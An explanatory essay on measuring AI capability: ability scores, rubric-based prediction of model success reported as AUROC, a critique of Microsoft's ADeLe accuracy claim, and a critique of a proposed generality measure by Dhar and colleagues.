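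Unlike an average score, an ability score doesn't depend much on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama-3.1-405B correctly answered 62% of the questions that mainly tested natural science, and its ability score was 4.3. If the testers had repeated the hardest questions 500 times, its average would have fallen below 40%, while its ability score would have stayed at 4.3. But too many questions of one kind at the same level can still skew the ability score. If the level 4 questions were mostly about chemistry, for example, the score would mostly reflect the model's skill in chemistry.

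The table below gives prediction accuracy as an AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen success as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The figures are averages over the fifteen models, with more weight on the better ones.

| What the predictor uses | Tasks it has seen | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
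| Demands from the rubrics | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model fine-tuned on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Simple numerical summaries of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The rubrics give better predictions than the fine-tuned model on unfamiliar tasks, but not on familiar ones. Training the rubric-based predictor took 4 seconds per model, compared with 300 hours for the fine-tuned model. The predictor's probabilities were off by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. Predictions got worse on new benchmarks mainly for models that reason at length. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

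Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the work, reports about 88% prediction accuracy on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B in its summary, *ADeLe*. That figure probably comes from the two models' AUROC scores on familiar tasks, 0.88 and 0.87, which are not percentages of correct predictions. On new tasks, the scores were 0.85 and 0.84.

All fifteen models are old and few of the questions are at level 5, so the same set would probably not measure today's best models well. The questions are also one-off text exercises. *Universal Intelligence* distinguishes such "static" tests from "dynamic" ones, where the examiner gives feedback after each problem and watches the test-taker improve. A profile from static questions shows what a model can do now, but gives little evidence of how well it would do a job it had to learn.

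### One number or a profile

A profile is clearly more useful to a buyer than a test score. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on a harder one, and neither score helps a firm whose work is unlike both tests. With a profile, the firm can grade its own tasks, such as handling invoices, against the rubrics and estimate how often the model will succeed before anybody writes a prompt. The firm also learns which demands the model can't meet. This suggests where set-up is needed, but not how many hours it will take.

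The disadvantage is that profiles rarely give a ranking of systems. If one model is better on eleven scales and another on seven, somebody still has to decide how much each scale matters. But the buyer, who knows what the work involves, now makes that decision instead of the benchmark's author.

People tracking AI's progress over the years still need a single figure. Dhar and colleagues argue that it should describe generality rather than intelligence. They identify three assumptions in how people usually talk about intelligence: that a system should do many things, that a fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property behind the results. They think evaluation needs only the first. Their measure is expected performance over a range of tasks, where an environment Q specifies the tasks and how likely each one is.

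They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One trains for all three sports and succeeds. Another assumes that handball and badminton are representative, and the resulting robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and finds that no single version of it fits all three sports. The example supports their argument less than they suggest, because the successful engineer had polo on the list from the start. The second engineer failed by using the wrong list, and the proposed measure is open to the same mistake because somebody still has to choose Q.

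They also prove that averaging over *n* independent tasks reduces the error in the estimate of a system's performance by a factor of about √n. Near-duplicate tasks aren't independent, so a hundred tasks made up of ten versions each of ten tasks give roughly the accuracy of ten. The error is then about three times as large as it would be with a hundred independent tasks. Asking more questions on each task doesn't solve this, because the error from the choice of tasks shrinks only as the number of tasks grows. The proof includes this error, but the final formula leaves it out.

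Dhar and colleagues recognise that very different systems can have the same average, so they also adopt the idea of spread. However, their version of the formula doesn't work as intended. It measures how far successes lie from their average difficulty, so a system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has a spread of 9.1, while one that solves everything up to 5 has a spread of 3.2. The more capable system is therefore rated as less general, although neither has any gaps. Hernández-Orallo's formula gives both a spread of zero.

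The case for measuring generality directly is still persuasive, because it doesn't require settling what intelligence is. The measurement works best if testers publish Q before they see any results, draw new tasks from it for each round, and recalculate the ranking under several reasonable weightings. If one system needs less custom engineering than another, whether testers weight tasks by pay, frequency or difficulty, the choice of weights did not decide the result. If the order changes, as it did for the two systems at the start, they should report the ranking under each weighting.
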